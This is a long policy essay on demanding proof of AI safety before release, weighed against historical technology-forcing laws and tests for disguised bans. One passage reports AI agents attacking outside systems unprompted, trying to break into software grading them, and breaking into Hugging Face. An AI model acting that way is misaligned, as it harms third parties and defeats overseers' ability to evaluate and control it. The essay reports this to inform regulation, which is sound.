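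The argument is much weaker when the company did nothing wrong. A hospital may train a diagnostic model on records from 100,000 consenting patients, and one may later withdraw. The hospital has not profited from any breach, and destroying the model would harm the patients who rely on it. Including that patient's data in the next scheduled batch of deletions would honor the request at a reasonable cost. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, rather than seek massive fines because a model's output still resembles the deleted data.

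None of these remedies works well for open-weight models. The developer can retrain the model and publish a new version, and the GDPR may require it to notify companies that use the old one, but copies already downloaded don't change. If the developer uses an approximate method instead, anyone who has the new version can fine-tune it to recover what the method failed to remove, as Deeb and Roger did. If a legislature required erasing a person's data from every copy, developers could comply only by never publishing the weights of a model trained on personal data. Web data includes personal data, so such a law would in effect ban the open release of models trained on it.

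## The case for demanding what nobody can yet do, and its record

No developer can recall the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the law should require something close to that. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate forum that regulators should be able to shut down every copy of a system that crosses certain lines. Copies of open-source systems would have to register themselves and carry code that lets a regulator switch them off. Today's open-weight models don't work this way, and anyone who can edit a copy could probably remove such code. In November 2026 Russell suggested putting the control into hardware instead, as an unremovable security lock that manufacturers would build into chips, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of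 hands* (2026).

### What Russell wants developers to prove

Russell's principle is that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. He concedes that "safe" is still too vague for a legal test, so in his Senate statement he starts by asking for proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing national security secrets or defaming real people. A system that did any of these would come off the market at once. Taylor (2023) reports in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* that Russell has also proposed fining the developer 10 per cent of annual revenue.

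He expected such rules to make developers do the missing research on predictable and controllable AI, which makes them technology-forcing. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), to which Russell contributed, recommends making compliance difficult, requiring far more than simple output filters, so that the rules advance safety engineering. The article calls formal proof the "gold standard" but would also accept a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It acknowledges that several of its candidate rules, including those on defamation and weapons advice, lack agreed definitions, and that there are concerns about whether developers can comply.

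*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, says of whether developers of current language models could prove that their systems will stay within such limits that "probably they cannot". According to the post, nobody understands the models well enough, and a full analysis would probably show that they do cross the lines. It still argues that the right level of safety depends on what humanity needs to protect itself, whether or not developers can reach it, and it does not propose relaxing the limits.

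On this view, a developer's inability to comply is a problem with its product, not with the rule. Russell made this point in January 2026 with an analogy, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). Suppose airlines had bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aeroplanes. The regulator asks for safety guarantees, and the airlines reply that they can't give any because they don't know how the birds work and the birds keep eating the passengers. Nobody would conclude that the regulator had asked for too much. Russell accepts that training enormous opaque models may likewise be the wrong way to build AI. Companies can comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", he told reporters in 2025, according to thevergetoday's *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence,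 means AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect.

The bird analogy is convincing for dangers as serious as birds eating their passengers. It is less convincing for a rule that would take a whole product off the market over one lesser harm, and Russell's Senate list comes close to that when it puts defamation beside self-replication. Under such a rule, ChatGPT would have been withdrawn for its false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. A developer's inability to prove safety justifies withholding a product only if the danger is serious enough to outweigh what people lose by going without it.

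The general idea has gained political support. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that developers in mature high-risk industries already carry the burden of proof, and that regulators often require positive evidence of safety even for infants' cribs. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, called in September for criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Chen (2026) reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants AI to be regulated like nuclear power plants.

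### One chance in 100 million a year

Russell would set stricter standards for worse harms. At the January session he suggested that society might tolerate an AI system impersonating a human once a month. For extinction he would allow about one chance in 100 million a year. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he gave the same figure and compared it with the background risk from asteroids.

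With about 8 billion people alive, a risk of that size amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. If AI also saved a million lives a year, a regulator who counted only expected deaths among people now living would accept an extinction risk of up to one in 8,000 a year. To defend a limit 12,500 times stricter, Russell needs a further premise, such as that the generations who would never be born also matter, or that nobody may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes his complaint in February 2026 that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which suggests the second premise.

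Russell also uses the figure to argue that present AI is far too dangerous, but accounts of how far the risk exceeds that limit vary. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he put it at 100,000 to a million times the limit. The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, a column about a talk he gave in Munich, gives ten million. Much of the difference comes from comparing an annual limit with forecasts that state no period. Several chief executives have put the risk of catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. A 10 per cent risk spread over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, or a million times Russell's limit. Spread over a century, it is 100,000 times the limit. The executives' forecasts are guesses, and Russell testified that he could not say where such numbers came from. His case for putting the burden of proof on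 developers does not need them, because the developer would have to produce a credible estimate.

No developer could show from experience alone that the annual risk of a disaster is below one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 300 million years of operation without a disaster. Nuclear engineers face the same problem and calculate the risk instead. They list the ways a reactor could fail, measure how often each component breaks, and combine the results. If an accident requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails once in 1,000 times, the chance is one in a billion, provided the failures are independent. The failures at Fukushima in 2011 were not independent, because one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

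The nuclear precedent supports this method better than it supports Russell's numbers. In the 2025 interview he took one in ten million a year as an acceptable risk of meltdown, but American regulators' benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 a year. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or one for every 4,000. The US government also didn't publish its first comprehensive estimate of reactor risk until 1975, when dozens of American plants were already running. AI developers are further behind than reactor designers were then, because they have neither a complete list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe nor a failure rate for any of them.

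### Whether the evidence can come before the system

The main reply to Russell is that his condition may be circular. If evidence that a system is safe can come only from building and running it, a rule that demands the evidence first will prevent anyone from getting it. The blog post *red lines* (2025) argues that nobody can make a fusion reactor safe before knowing how to make one work, and that the same is true of AGI. It concedes that building first and fixing later will be "bloody", but argues that it will be safer in the long run.

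Drug regulators can avoid this circularity by requiring trial evidence before a company sells a new drug but allowing it to run the trials, beginning with animals and a few volunteers. Russell's rule likewise restricts release and leaves developers free to test. The objection is much stronger against a rule that applies before training, such as the early version of SB 1047 that the California Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22.

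A regulator can also allow release in stages. Suppose a chatbot completes 1,000 conversations without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that another 1,000 would produce at most three failures on average. If those are clean too, the regulator can allow 2,000 more on the same terms, then 4,000. Twenty doublings would take the chatbot from 1,000 conversations to a billion, and at no stage would the regulator have knowingly risked more than about three expected failures. The scheme assumes that later users resemble earlier ones and that the developer doesn't change the model in between. It suits harms that society can survive three times, but it cannot provide evidence against extinction, because nobody would survive the first failure.

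Tests inside the laboratory may not be safe either. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in 2026 without being asked to, and tried to break into the software grading their performance. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. If a system can escape from its test, a regulator would need to set conditions on the test as well as restrict release. Nuclear engineers did much of their dangerous early testing in the Idaho desert, where they deliberately destroyed a small reactor in a 1954 test, but a remote site gives little protection against a program that can reach the internet.

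Another answer is to gather evidence from smaller systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this would have failed in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them for safety to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight, and believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk from the next ones. If he is right, developers can learn a lot about safety without building anything stronger. But his comparison also shows the limit of such evidence, since a more capable model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor showed no sign of.

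Amodei wants to slow progress so that safety research can keep up. Russell rejected that approach in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. He compared it to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping there will be time to finish the tests. A new airliner enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Russell also noted that Amodei's essay accepts certification for models above certain levels of capability, so the two men may disagree less than the comparison suggests.

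Russell proposes to escape this circularity by changing what developers build. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone drives across it, because they know how steel behaves. Research on provably safe AI aims to allow similar predictions about AI systems. If it succeeds, the evidence that a system is safe will come from its design, and Russell's condition will no longer be circular. Until then, a strict version of his rule would be a conditional ban on powerful language models, and its effect would depend on whether the ban led to research that could end it. Other industries have faced similar demands, with mixed results.

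### The catalytic converter

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90 per cent by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent by 1976. No car on sale could meet these targets. Senator Thomas Eagleton recalled at a hearing of the Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution (1972) that Congress had relied heavily on health officials' data, which showed that clean air would require cuts of 92.5 to 99 per cent. Congress had started from what people needed, as Russell's allies want legislators to do for AI.

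The law allowed the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to give a manufacturer one more year to comply if it met certain conditions, as Boggs explains in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The truck maker International Harvester and the three big car companies applied for the extension in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused, although a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reported that the technology was not yet available. The companies went to court.

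In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit sent back the EPA's refusal to give car manufacturers an extra year to comply. The EPA had predicted that they could comply on time, and the court wanted a reasoned explanation of why that prediction was reliable. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the court demanded this especially because the agency had departed from expert findings and because wrongly refusing the extra year was riskier than wrongly granting it. A mistaken refusal might have shut down much of the car industry, while a mistaken extension would have meant slightly dirtier air for a while.

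Ruckelshaus issued a new ruling that April, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). He granted the year but set interim limits, which were strictest in California. Time reported that the chairman of General Motors was "dismayed" and that Henry Ford II talked of legal action. The argument centred on the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns most of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. General Motors warned that fitting converters to all its 1975 models could conceivably halt production.

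It fitted catalytic converters anyway, and most new American cars had one in the 1975 model year. Russell Train, who had succeeded Ruckelshaus at the EPA, had predicted in a letter reprinted in the Congressional Record that converters would save petrol, and the average fuel economy of new cars did rise that year. The original emissions targets were postponed several times. The 90 per cent cut in hydrocarbons took effect in 1980 and the cut in carbon monoxide in 1981. The nitrogen oxide target, which needed a more sophisticated converter, did not take effect until the 1990s.

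The rule therefore worked, five or six years late, and the extensions helped it survive. Carmakers had a head start because the engineer Eugene Houdry had built catalytic devices for exhaust fumes in the 1950s. The government also removed an obstacle that carmakers could not. Lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, so the EPA ordered large filling stations to stock unleaded fuel from 1974.

Leading AI developers resemble the carmakers of 1970 in their wealth, engineering talent and control over their own product. But they have no equivalent of Houdry's catalyst for most of Russell's list, and no test measures deception as reliably as a laboratory measures grams of carbon monoxide per mile. If a mistaken release could kill everybody, a court that compared the two mistakes as Leventhal did would reach a different result. It would favour refusing the extension, provided the government could show that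 the danger was real.

### A quota for a fuel that hardly existed

Congress tried again in 2007, this time to create an industry. It required refiners to blend increasing amounts of cellulosic biofuel, made from inedible plant material such as straw and wood, into petrol and diesel. The quota started at 100 million gallons in 2010 and was to reach 16 billion by 2022. Each year the EPA had to cut the quota to the amount it expected producers to make. Refiners that could not find enough fuel had to buy credits from the government.

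Even the reduced quotas were far too high. The EPA set the 2012 quota at 8.65 million gallons, although producers had supplied no qualifying fuel in 2010 or 2011. They supplied about 20,000 gallons in 2012. The refiners sued, and in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013) the D.C. Circuit struck down the 2012 quota because the agency had deliberately favored a high forecast to encourage the new industry. The court held that a forecast must aim at accuracy.

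The EPA had defended its approach as technology-forcing, but the court rejected the comparison with cars because carmakers had to improve their own product, while refiners had no special knowledge of how to make fuel from straw and no way to speed up the companies that made it. Penalising refiners therefore put pressure on the wrong firms. By 2022 the EPA had cut the quota to 630 million gallons, about 4 per cent of the original target, and most of what counted towards it was gas from landfills and farm waste.

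An AI rule could repeat this mistake by placing a duty on the wrong company. A hospital or a small software firm that builds on another company's closed model cannot do research on the model's honesty, however large the fine, but the developer that trains the model can. Russell's proposal puts the duty on the developer, and in this respect it resembles the Clean Air Act more than the biofuel quota.

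### Two gun laws that produced no guns

California's microstamping law placed the duty on manufacturers, but they still did not comply. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court refused to strike the law down on the ground that compliance was impossible. When a federal judge blocked the requirement on constitutional grounds in 2023, ten years after it took effect, no company was selling a pistol that met it.

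One reason is that manufacturers had little to lose by refusing to comply. They could keep selling models that the state had approved before 2013, and customers in most other states could buy the new ones. By contrast, a carmaker that ignored the Clean Air Act could not have sold its new cars anywhere in the United States. The law was also supposed to wait until the technology was ready, but its test for readiness was whether patents prevented more than one manufacturer from using the technology. California's Department of Justice certified in 2013 that they didn't, without establishing whether the marks would be legible. In 2023 California passed a replacement law that postpones the requirement to 2028 and makes it depend on an official finding that microstamping is viable.

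New Jersey designed its 2002 law on "smart guns", which only an authorised user can fire, to avoid demanding the impossible. Three years after the state's attorney general found such guns on sale anywhere in the country, New Jersey dealers would have to stop selling all other new handguns. Opponents could therefore block the mandate by keeping smart guns off the market. In 2014 dealers in California and Maryland planned to stock a German model, the Armatix iP1, but dropped the idea after furious protests from gun owners, some of whom made threats. In 2019 New Jersey replaced the mandate with a milder requirement that dealers stock at least one approved smart gun.

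These laws suggest two ways an AI rule could discourage the research it depends on. If the rule exempted all models already on the market, developers might keep selling those and put off the difficult work, as the gunmakers did. If it required every developer to adopt a safety method as soon as one company showed that it worked, companies that disliked the cost would have a reason to hide promising results. A law could counter this by rewarding the first developer to succeed, for example by letting it release models that its rivals could not.

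### Waiting for somebody else's proof

In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste. The legislature passed it days before voters rejected a stricter ballot measure. Two utilities challenged the law, and the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Energy Commission* (1983). Only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, but California said it was worried about the cost of plants with nowhere to put their waste. The Court accepted this explanation and declined to search for the legislators' true motive.

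Nearly half a century later, the Commission still had not made the finding, and nobody had built a new plant under the law. Geologists have long favoured burying the waste deep underground, and Finland has built a repository to do so. But no utility could have met the condition, however much it spent on research, because the condition depended on a federal decision. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the federal government abandoned the project around 2010 after years of opposition from that state.

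Wisconsin's 1998 "Prove It First" law applied to the mining of sulphide ores, which can leak acid into rivers. To get a permit, a company had to identify a mine in the United States or Canada that had operated for ten years without polluting water, and one that had been closed for ten years without doing so. The requirement seems prudent, and it wasn't circular because the evidence could come from mines elsewhere. But if every state and province had adopted the same law, no new mine could have supplied that evidence.

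No company obtained a permit for a sulphide mine while the law was in force. The legislature repealed it in 2017, which let companies apply again without showing that any mine had met the old test. Still, no such mine had opened by early 2025, so the law may not have been the only obstacle. People on both sides called the law a moratorium, so it is hard to describe it as a disguised ban.

California's nuclear law shows a risk in proposals to halt advanced AI until a government body certifies a method of control. If that body has no deadline, budget or duty to decide, a conditional ban can become permanent without anyone having shown that safety cannot be achieved. Wisconsin's approach would be even harder to apply to AI. A long record from an old mine is useful because acid may take decades to appear, but few AI models stay in use for even three years. By the time a model had a ten-year record,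 that record would be of little use in judging its successors.

### Why one rule worked

The six laws differed in whether anyone knew how to comply, whether the duty fell on firms that could do the research, whether officials could measure success, and what happened if everyone failed.

| Law | Known method | Duty on those able to invent | Measurable target | Relief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
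| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Early catalysts | Yes | Grams per mile | One-year extension | Two of three targets met by 1981 |
| Biofuel quota, 2007 | Small pilot plants | No | Gallons | Lower quotas, credits | 4 per cent of the 2022 target |
| Microstamping, 2007 | Disputed prototypes | Yes | Legible marks | Old models exempt | No compliant pistol by 2023 |
| Smart guns, 2002 | Prototypes | Yes | First retail sale | No duty until then | Replaced in 2019 |
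| Nuclear moratorium, 1976 | Deep burial | No | Federal approval | None | No new plants |
| Mining law, 1998 | Disputed | No | Ten-year records | None | Repealed in 2017 |

Six cases chosen for their fame can't prove what makes such laws succeed, but they do rule out some simple explanations. A measurable target was not enough, since the fuel mandate's target in gallons was as easy to measure as one in grams. A waiver was not enough either, because it excused the refiners but did not produce any fuel. The Clean Air Act had all four advantages, and it also threatened large companies with losing a market they could not do without.

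An older US rule on factory air, from 1974, had most of the same features. It limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make plastic, to one part per million. The industry said this was impossible and predicted enormous job losses. Officials let factories use respirators wherever equipment could not yet reach the limit. Most plants complied within about two years, largely by sealing leaks and recovering gas they had been wasting.

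A rule that a closed model must resist jailbreaking by skilled testers for a stated number of hours has similar advantages. A legislature could set that number well above the present level and reasonably hope that developers would reach it. A law requiring proof that a model will never deceive anyone would have only one of these advantages, that the duty would fall on capable firms. Such a law would be closer to California's nuclear moratorium, though developers could work on the problem themselves.

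### Industries that said it could not be done

In 1975 the Congressional Record reprinted an article containing the line "What Detroit says sometimes needs to be taken with a grain of salt." Supporters of strict AI rules make the same point about Silicon Valley, and studies comparing predicted with actual costs give it some support.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 28 rules, most of them on pollution or workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only three. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) that firms often complied more cheaply than officials had expected because they invented methods nobody had foreseen. Complying with the vinyl chloride rule cost about a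 quarter of the $1 billion the government's consultants had forecast.

However, much of this evidence concerns forecasts by government agencies, which had no commercial reason to exaggerate. Harrington and his colleagues also found that the agencies underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. Total costs were lower than predicted partly because the rules removed less pollution than planned and some firms did not comply at all. Savings that arose this way are not evidence of innovation.

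The studies also leave out rules that nobody could meet, because researchers can measure what a rule cost only if firms complied with it. Those are the rules most like the ones at issue here. With both microstamping and cellulosic biofuel, the industry said the target was out of reach and was right for at least a decade.

The cost studies are good evidence against exaggerated claims of economic infeasibility, the lawyers' term for ruinous expense. They are much weaker evidence about technological infeasibility, the term *Judicial Review Under the Clean Air Act* uses for engineering problems that prevent compliance. The complaint that nobody can prove a language model honest is a claim of technological infeasibility.

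An industry's protest is still some evidence that a rule is infeasible. Suppose one in five proposed rules is infeasible, and companies call all of those impossible, along with half of the feasible ones. Out of 100 proposals, they would protest against 60 and be right in 20 cases. A regulator who hears a protest should therefore raise the estimated chance that the rule is infeasible from one in five to one in three, and ask to see the companies' test results.

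## How to tell precaution from concealed prohibition

Test results can show a regulator whether developers are able to comply with a rule, but not whether the people who wrote it wanted the activity to stop. Courts and trade tribunals have faced similar questions in disputes over street traders, cannabis, salmon and abortion clinics, and mostly answered them without trying to determine what the rule-makers intended.

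### Why intent is hard to read

Legislators can vote for the same bill with different intentions. When the California Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16, some supporters may have hoped that developers would stop training on copyrighted work, while others expected developers to comply and continue. In its *Dobbs* decision on abortion, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) repeated an old warning that inquiries into legislators' motives are "a hazardous matter". Historians had argued that hostility to Catholic immigrants helped to produce the abortion laws of the nineteenth century. The Court replied that the historians relied almost entirely on one prominent campaigner, whose views revealed little about the hundreds of lawmakers who voted for those laws. It added that even a legislator's own speech shows only what moved that legislator. In *PG&E v. Energy Commission*, the Court had likewise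 accepted California's economic reason for its nuclear moratorium without looking for a hidden one.

Lawmakers can also write an impossible rule in good faith. The audits were cut from AB 1064 largely to save money, and perhaps nobody intended to leave companies without a set way to show that they complied.

Claims by a rule's opponents and sponsors are weak evidence of whether it is a concealed ban. Opponents risk little by calling a strict rule a ban, since lawmakers may weaken the rule if they believe the charge and will leave it unchanged if they don't. Sponsors have an incentive to deny the charge, because a safety standard is easier to pass than a ban.

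A rule is a disguised ban if the rule-makers knew it would stop an activity and accepted that, even if they did not want it to. What they knew is easier to establish than what they wanted. Letters, hearings and successive drafts often show what they had been told and what they did next.

### A power to regulate street traders

In the 1890s, Toronto's council had authority from Ontario to license, regulate and govern hawkers, who sold goods in the street. It used this power to pass a by-law forbidding them to trade in an important part of the city. In *Toronto v. Virgo* (1896), the Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, held the by-law invalid. Lord Davey reasoned that a power to regulate a trade implies that the trade will continue. The council could restrict where and when hawkers worked if it needed to prevent a nuisance or keep order, but nobody had suggested they were causing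 a nuisance.

The judges compared the by-law's effect with the power the council had received, without asking why the council wanted the hawkers gone. They were not satisfied that hawkers could still trade in other streets.

This reasoning still allows a regulator to require licences. In *Perera v. Fernando*, a 1914 case from Ceylon, counsel argued that a power to regulate markets included a power to license them, and therefore to prohibit markets without a licence. Licensing could hardly work without such a prohibition, but it becomes a problem when nobody can obtain the licence.

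*Virgo* also applies only to bodies whose powers are delegated to them, such as cities and government agencies. California's legislature can ban many products outright, so the case would not have helped a company challenge AB 1064. It is more relevant to the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because the Commerce Department has only the powers Congress gave it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the use of export controls on access to AI models unprecedented. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' online use of American software, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that. If remote use is not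 an export, the department lacked the power to restrict it, even if it had good reasons to do so.

### Evidence that the ban itself prevents

American law sorts hazardous drugs into five schedules. In 1970, Congress put cannabis in Schedule I, the strictest, which is for drugs with "no currently accepted medical use". Two campaign groups asked the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to move it to Schedule II, which would have let doctors prescribe it. The agency's own administrative judge agreed, because a "respectable minority" of doctors accepted its medical uses. The head of the DEA called that standard "preposterous" and applied an eight-factor test.

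In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1991), the D.C. Circuit found a problem with three of the DEA's criteria for deciding whether a drug had a currently accepted medical use. The drug had to be generally available, appear in standard medical references, and be used by a substantial share of doctors. But Schedule I exists partly to make such drugs hard for doctors to get. A doctor who wanted to use one had to submit a research plan for federal approval, register with the DEA and keep special records. The court could not see how any Schedule I drug could come into general use, and it suspected that the reference books would leave out a drug that few doctors prescribed.

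Judge Laurence Silberman wrote, "Impossible requirements imposed by an agency are perforce unreasonable." The court told the DEA to explain how it had used the three factors, but did not accuse it of bad faith or move cannabis to another schedule. It also let the agency insist on clinical trials instead of doctors' anecdotes, since trials were difficult but not logically impossible.

The DEA then adopted a revised test, which still required adequate and well-controlled studies. The court approved it in 1994, and the D.C. Circuit (2013) later upheld another refusal to reclassify cannabis. In 2024 the Justice Department's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* concluded that the DEA's approach was "impermissibly narrow" and endorsed a two-part alternative from the health department. Mikos (2024) argues that both tests are virtually impossible to pass for a drug already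 in Schedule I. Schedule I restrictions make it very hard to run the studies the DEA requires. The health department requires widespread clinical experience, which doctors can gain only after campaigners persuade voters in many states to allow medical use.

The DEA had removed the logical contradiction but kept a practical barrier nearly as high. An AI regulator could do the same. A rule requiring years of safe public use before public release would contradict itself, as the three factors did. If the regulator instead required trials that needed its permission, but rarely gave it, the rule would be coherent and the product would still stay off the market.

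The California Supreme Court refused to treat impossibility of compliance as a reason to strike down the microstamping law, but that law was a statute. American courts generally require an agency to give sound reasons for its rules, and they demand much less of a legislature. Proof that compliance is impossible might therefore lead a court to strike down an agency's AI rule but leave an identical statute in force.

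### Salmon, bait and goldfish

Members of the World Trade Organization may decide how cautious to be about animal disease. But under Article 5.5 of the agreement on health measures, they may not treat comparable risks with arbitrarily different degrees of caution if the result is discrimination or "a disguised restriction on international trade". Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon to protect its fish from disease. Canada complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Australia.

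The judges compared salmon with other fish. Australia let in herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, although the evidence suggested that these were at least as likely to bring in disease. The ruling lists three "warning signals" of a disguised restriction:

- The difference in treatment was arbitrary.
- The difference was large, because Australia banned one product and tolerated the others.
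- Australia had not based the ban on a proper assessment of the risk.

The judges also noted that a 1995 draft government report had recommended admitting salmon under certain conditions, but the final 1996 report recommended keeping the ban. Australia had not adequately explained the change. The panel that first heard the case suspected pressure from the Australian salmon industry.

None of these warning signals was enough by itself, and the Appellate Body rejected another factor because it only restated the first signal. Suppose one strict rule in ten is a disguised ban, and a warning signal is three times as likely to appear with a disguised ban as with an honest rule. One signal raises the probability of a disguised ban from 10 to 25 per cent. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises it to 50 per cent, and a third raises it to 75 per cent. If the third only restates the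 first, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

Article 5.6 separately covers less restrictive alternatives. A complaining country must show that an alternative is technically and economically feasible, achieves the level of protection the importing country has chosen, and restricts trade significantly less. Australia's final report had listed five options, from heat treatment to only gutting the fish. The panel found that Australia had broken this rule too, but the Appellate Body reversed the finding because the panel had examined a heat-treatment requirement instead of the ban.

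The ruling left Australia free to protect its fish from disease by other means. Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import guidelines, which Canada also challenged (Taylor, 2000, *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*).

### The Texas clinics

In 2013 Texas passed a law requiring doctors who performed abortions to have the right to admit patients to a hospital within 30 miles, and abortion clinics to meet the standards for surgical centres. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 Supreme Court precedent, forbade laws whose "purpose or effect" was to put a substantial obstacle in the way of a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb.

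In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both requirements by five votes to three, after weighing the burden of each against its medical benefit. The number of clinics had fallen from about 40 to about 20 when the hospital requirement took effect, and the surgical-centre requirement would have left seven or eight. Upgrading a clinic to that standard would have cost between $1 million and $3 million. As for benefits, fewer than one first-trimester patient in 400 suffered a major complication, and Texas could not point to any woman whom the hospital requirement would have helped.

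The majority also noted that childbirth was 14 times as likely as abortion to cause death, but Texas let midwives attend births at home. Texas had wholly or partly exempted about two-thirds of the facilities subject to the surgical-centre standards, but had exempted no abortion clinics.

The majority based its decision on these facts and did not need to find that Texas had meant to close clinics. Justice Ginsburg, who agreed with the result, came closer to judging motive when she wrote that it was "beyond rational belief" that the law could genuinely protect women's health. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that judges should not settle uncertain medical questions for the legislature.

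*Hellerstedt* no longer protects abortion clinics. *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* in 2022, and a state now needs only a rational basis for an abortion law. The Court also called the old test unworkable, because judges could not say how large an obstacle had to be, or how many women it had to affect, to make a law invalid. Even in 2016, an AI company could not have relied on *Hellerstedt* against an ordinary product rule, since the majority distinguished laws that burden a constitutional right from economic regulation, which judges review less strictly. But the facts the majority collected would still help anyone judge whether a safety rule does what its sponsors say.

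### Questions that the public record can answer

The judges in *Virgo* and the cannabis case looked at a rule's effect, meaning what it left people able to do. The Appellate Body looked mainly at unequal treatment of similar risks, which it treated as a sign of a disguised restriction. *Casey* allowed the justices to consider purpose, but in *Hellerstedt* they relied on effect and unequal treatment. None of the four decisions depended on proof of what an official privately wanted.

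Anyone assessing an AI rule can do much the same by asking:

- Does the text describe a state of affairs that would satisfy it? Its sponsors should be able to say what a compliant product would look like.
- Who judges compliance, and on what evidence? If nobody has set a standard, a developer cannot know when it has done enough.
- What did the sponsors do when someone told them that developers could not comply? They might have amended the rule or defended it with evidence. Pressing on without an answer suggests that they accepted the consequences.
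- Do comparable risks face the same standard?
- Does the rule provide time, money or a review date for the missing method?
- Did the sponsors refuse a feasible wording that would have served the same aim equally well?
- Would the sponsors accept a product that complied? If they would look for another reason to forbid it, the condition is a pretext.

The table applies these questions to five measures, using the final text of each bill. "Unclear" means the evidence does not settle the answer, and "not public" means the government has not released it.

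| | AB 1064 | AB 412 | SB 1047 | June 2026 order | Russell's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would satisfy it? | Depends on how courts read "foreseeably" | A competent, good-faith search | Reasonable care | A licence, but the criteria are not public | Proof or a safety case, but some limits lack definitions |
| Who judges, and on what evidence? | Courts, with no set evidence | Courts, on the quality of the search | Courts, on the developer's precautions | Commerce Department, on evidence that is not public | A regulator that finds the evidence convincing |
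| Response to "impossible" | Removed the clause on emotional attachment | Replaced the list of works with a search | Adopted a more familiar standard | Held talks, then cleared a list of users | Developers should wait until they can comply |
| Same standard for comparable risks? | Mostly | Mostly | Not for smaller models | Disputed | Partly |
| Time, money or review? | Until 2027, covered only users known to be children | 30 days, and 30 more after a warning | Thresholds open to revision from 2027 | None, as it took effect at once | No deadline, and testing may continue |
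| Feasible wording refused? | Unclear | No, the sponsor accepted one | No, on the standard of care | Not public | Unclear |
| Compliant product accepted? | Sponsors said yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after 18 days | Russell says yes |

The sponsors of AB 412 and SB 1047 repeatedly changed their bills to make compliance easier. This is some evidence of good faith, but a sponsor who wanted a ban might also accept amendments to win votes. The final texts are better evidence, since most developers could have satisfied them and stayed in business. SB 1047 treated smaller models more leniently, even though some might have been just as dangerous. Its drafters had no reliable way to measure danger before training, so they used size as a rough substitute. Because they had a reason for the distinction, it is a weaker sign of a concealed ban than Australia's treatment of bait.

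AB 1064 was weakest on evidence, but its sponsors removed the clause that companies had called impossible. One sponsor, Common Sense Media, later helped propose the framework behind SB 1119. These actions fit a badly drafted precaution better than a concealed prohibition.

Of the five, the June 2026 order shows the most warning signals. The department imposed it by letter, which Rozenshtein explains avoids the usual public notice and comment. Anthropic's customers therefore had no chance to explain how the order would affect them. He calls the letter "standardless" and cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. An official denied that those models were comparable, but the department published no comparison.

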